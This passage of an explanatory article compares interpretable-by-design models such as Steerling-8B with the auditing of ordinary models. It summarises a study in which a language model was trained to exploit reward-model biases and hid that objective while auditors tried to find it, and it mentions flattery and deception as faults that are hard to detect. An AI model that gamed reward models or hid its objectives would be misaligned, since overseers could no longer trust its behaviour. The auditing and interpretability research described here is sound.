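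The team's curves, extended to unlimited computing, would give the readable models a lower loss, 1.19 compared with 1.86. The margins of error are wide, and the difference more likely reflects the handicap of the smallest models than a real advantage. The results show no sign that the performance penalty for readability grows with model size, but the matched pairs were all far smaller than Steerling.

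Guide Labs also compared Steerling with open models of similar size on seven benchmarks. Steerling averaged 51.6%. LLaMA 2 7B, which took about twice as much computing to train, averaged 48.2%, and LLaMA 3 8B, which took about 16 times as much, averaged 60.0%. Steerling's lead over LLaMA 2 comes from the two mathematics benchmarks, especially a set of school problems on which it scored 44.4% to LLaMA 2's 13.1%. On the other five, LLaMA 2 averaged 64.0% and Steerling 61.8%. The models also learned from different data, so these scores can't be used to measure how much readability lowers performance.

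### Testing Steerling from outside

Anyone can download Steerling's weights, and Morishige's *Can You See What's Inside?* describes running the model on a local computer, so outsiders can test whether its concepts behave as their names suggest. The scaling results are harder to check because Guide Labs released the model without its training code.

A forum post, also called *Steerling-8B*, objects that training concept scores to match labels could make a model look interpretable without the concepts having any causal effect on its decisions. This is literally false for the model's last step, where each concept adds directly to the scores of possible tokens, so changing one concept while holding the rest fixed changes those scores. But the transformer may already have determined the answer from factors that no named concept represents, and the concepts may then only describe the answer's subject.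 Outsiders could test for this by changing a hidden cause of the model's answers, such as a patient's sex, and checking whether the listed concepts change when the answer does.

The published account of Steerling's training offers little evidence that its concepts help people find unexpected faults. Madsen's team describes four problems with the main run: falling scores on two benchmarks, overlapping concepts, weak mathematics and coding, and unreliable steering. The team found all four through benchmarks, training curves and steering tests, rather than by reading the concepts behind an answer and noticing one that should not have been there.

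The list of concepts may also omit the most important faults, because the team drew it from the subjects, purposes and styles of documents. A passage that flatters a reader may receive a label for its tone, but a tendency to flatter whoever is asking is a property of the model rather than of any passage. That tendency could be spread across several unnamed concepts, or depend on calculations that take place before any concept gets a score.

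### Auditing an ordinary model for a hidden objective

The rival approach is to investigate an ordinary language model. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* by giving a model an objective without telling the investigators what it was. They first trained the model on documents describing supposed biases in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. One such bias was a preference for recipes containing chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit some of these biases, and it began to exploit others that were only described in the documents.

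Four teams investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three found it. Those three had the model's weights and training data, and they used sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data, and prompts designed to draw out the behaviour. The fourth team could only query the model, and failed. Queries were enough in the stroke-trial audit, but those models had 25 inputs and the auditor knew which kinds of flaw to report.

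This is better evidence about finding an unwanted objective than anything published on sparse transformers or Steerling, and it came from a model that wasn't designed to be interpretable. But the researchers tested only one model and had planted the objective in it. The successful teams had both the weights and the training data, so their success doesn't show how much the sparse autoencoders contributed.

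Explanations of ordinary models also leave causes uncertain. Lee and colleagues point out that several features can appear to influence the same behaviour, with no principled way to tell which is responsible. Madsen's team adds that sparse autoencoders trained from different random starting points find different features. Steerling's named concepts stay the same across versions, so an inspector could compare versions concept by concept. That would help with a fault that matches a named concept, provided the concept carries the same information in both versions.

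### Too much for people to read

Steerling has about 133,000 concepts, named and unnamed. Reading them all at one minute each would take more than 2,200 hours, over a year of full-time work, and would cover only the last step of the calculation. Sparse circuits cover more of the calculation but take longer to study. Gao's team spent a day on each of three circuits, for tasks as simple as closing a quotation mark. Daniel Kokotajlo, replying to Gao's forum post, asked how the method could scale to something like a model's high-level goals, which presumably involve far more than two neurons and two attention channels.

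According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variation in a behaviour, because models often have several redundant ways of producing it. Parts outside the circuit may handle unusual cases. If so, an inspector who read only the main circuit would miss the cases that matter most for safety. Detailed maps of how features influence one another don't solve this, because people can follow the maps only after pruning them or grouping their parts, which could lose a rare pathway.

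Supporters of readable models expect other language models to do most of the reading. Gao's team suspects that automated readers are held back by a lack of good units to analyze, and that sparse circuits could supply them. Steerling's named concepts could also serve as these units. But if an automated reader wrongly flagged just 1% of Steerling's concepts, people would have about 1,300 false alarms to investigate. Scores for automatic descriptions would not shorten that list, because they measure whether a description is accurate, not whether the concept is harmful.

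An inspector can reduce the work by starting from one troubling answer and reading only the concepts that contributed most to it. This is quick, but someone has to notice the answer first.

Studying a readable model avoids much of this work, because researchers need to understand it only once and can then look for the same faults in other models. Besides the shared bracket fault, Gao's team found that sparse and ordinary models have trouble predicting the same tokens, and that they agree on this about as closely as two ordinary models trained from different random starting points. This makes it plausible that they work in similar ways, although models can make the same errors for different reasons. The researchers also accept that more capable models may do some things in ways that have no simple description. A readable model at the level of GPT-3 might never develop the goals or deceptions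 that people most want to find, in which case researchers could not use it to learn how to recognise them.
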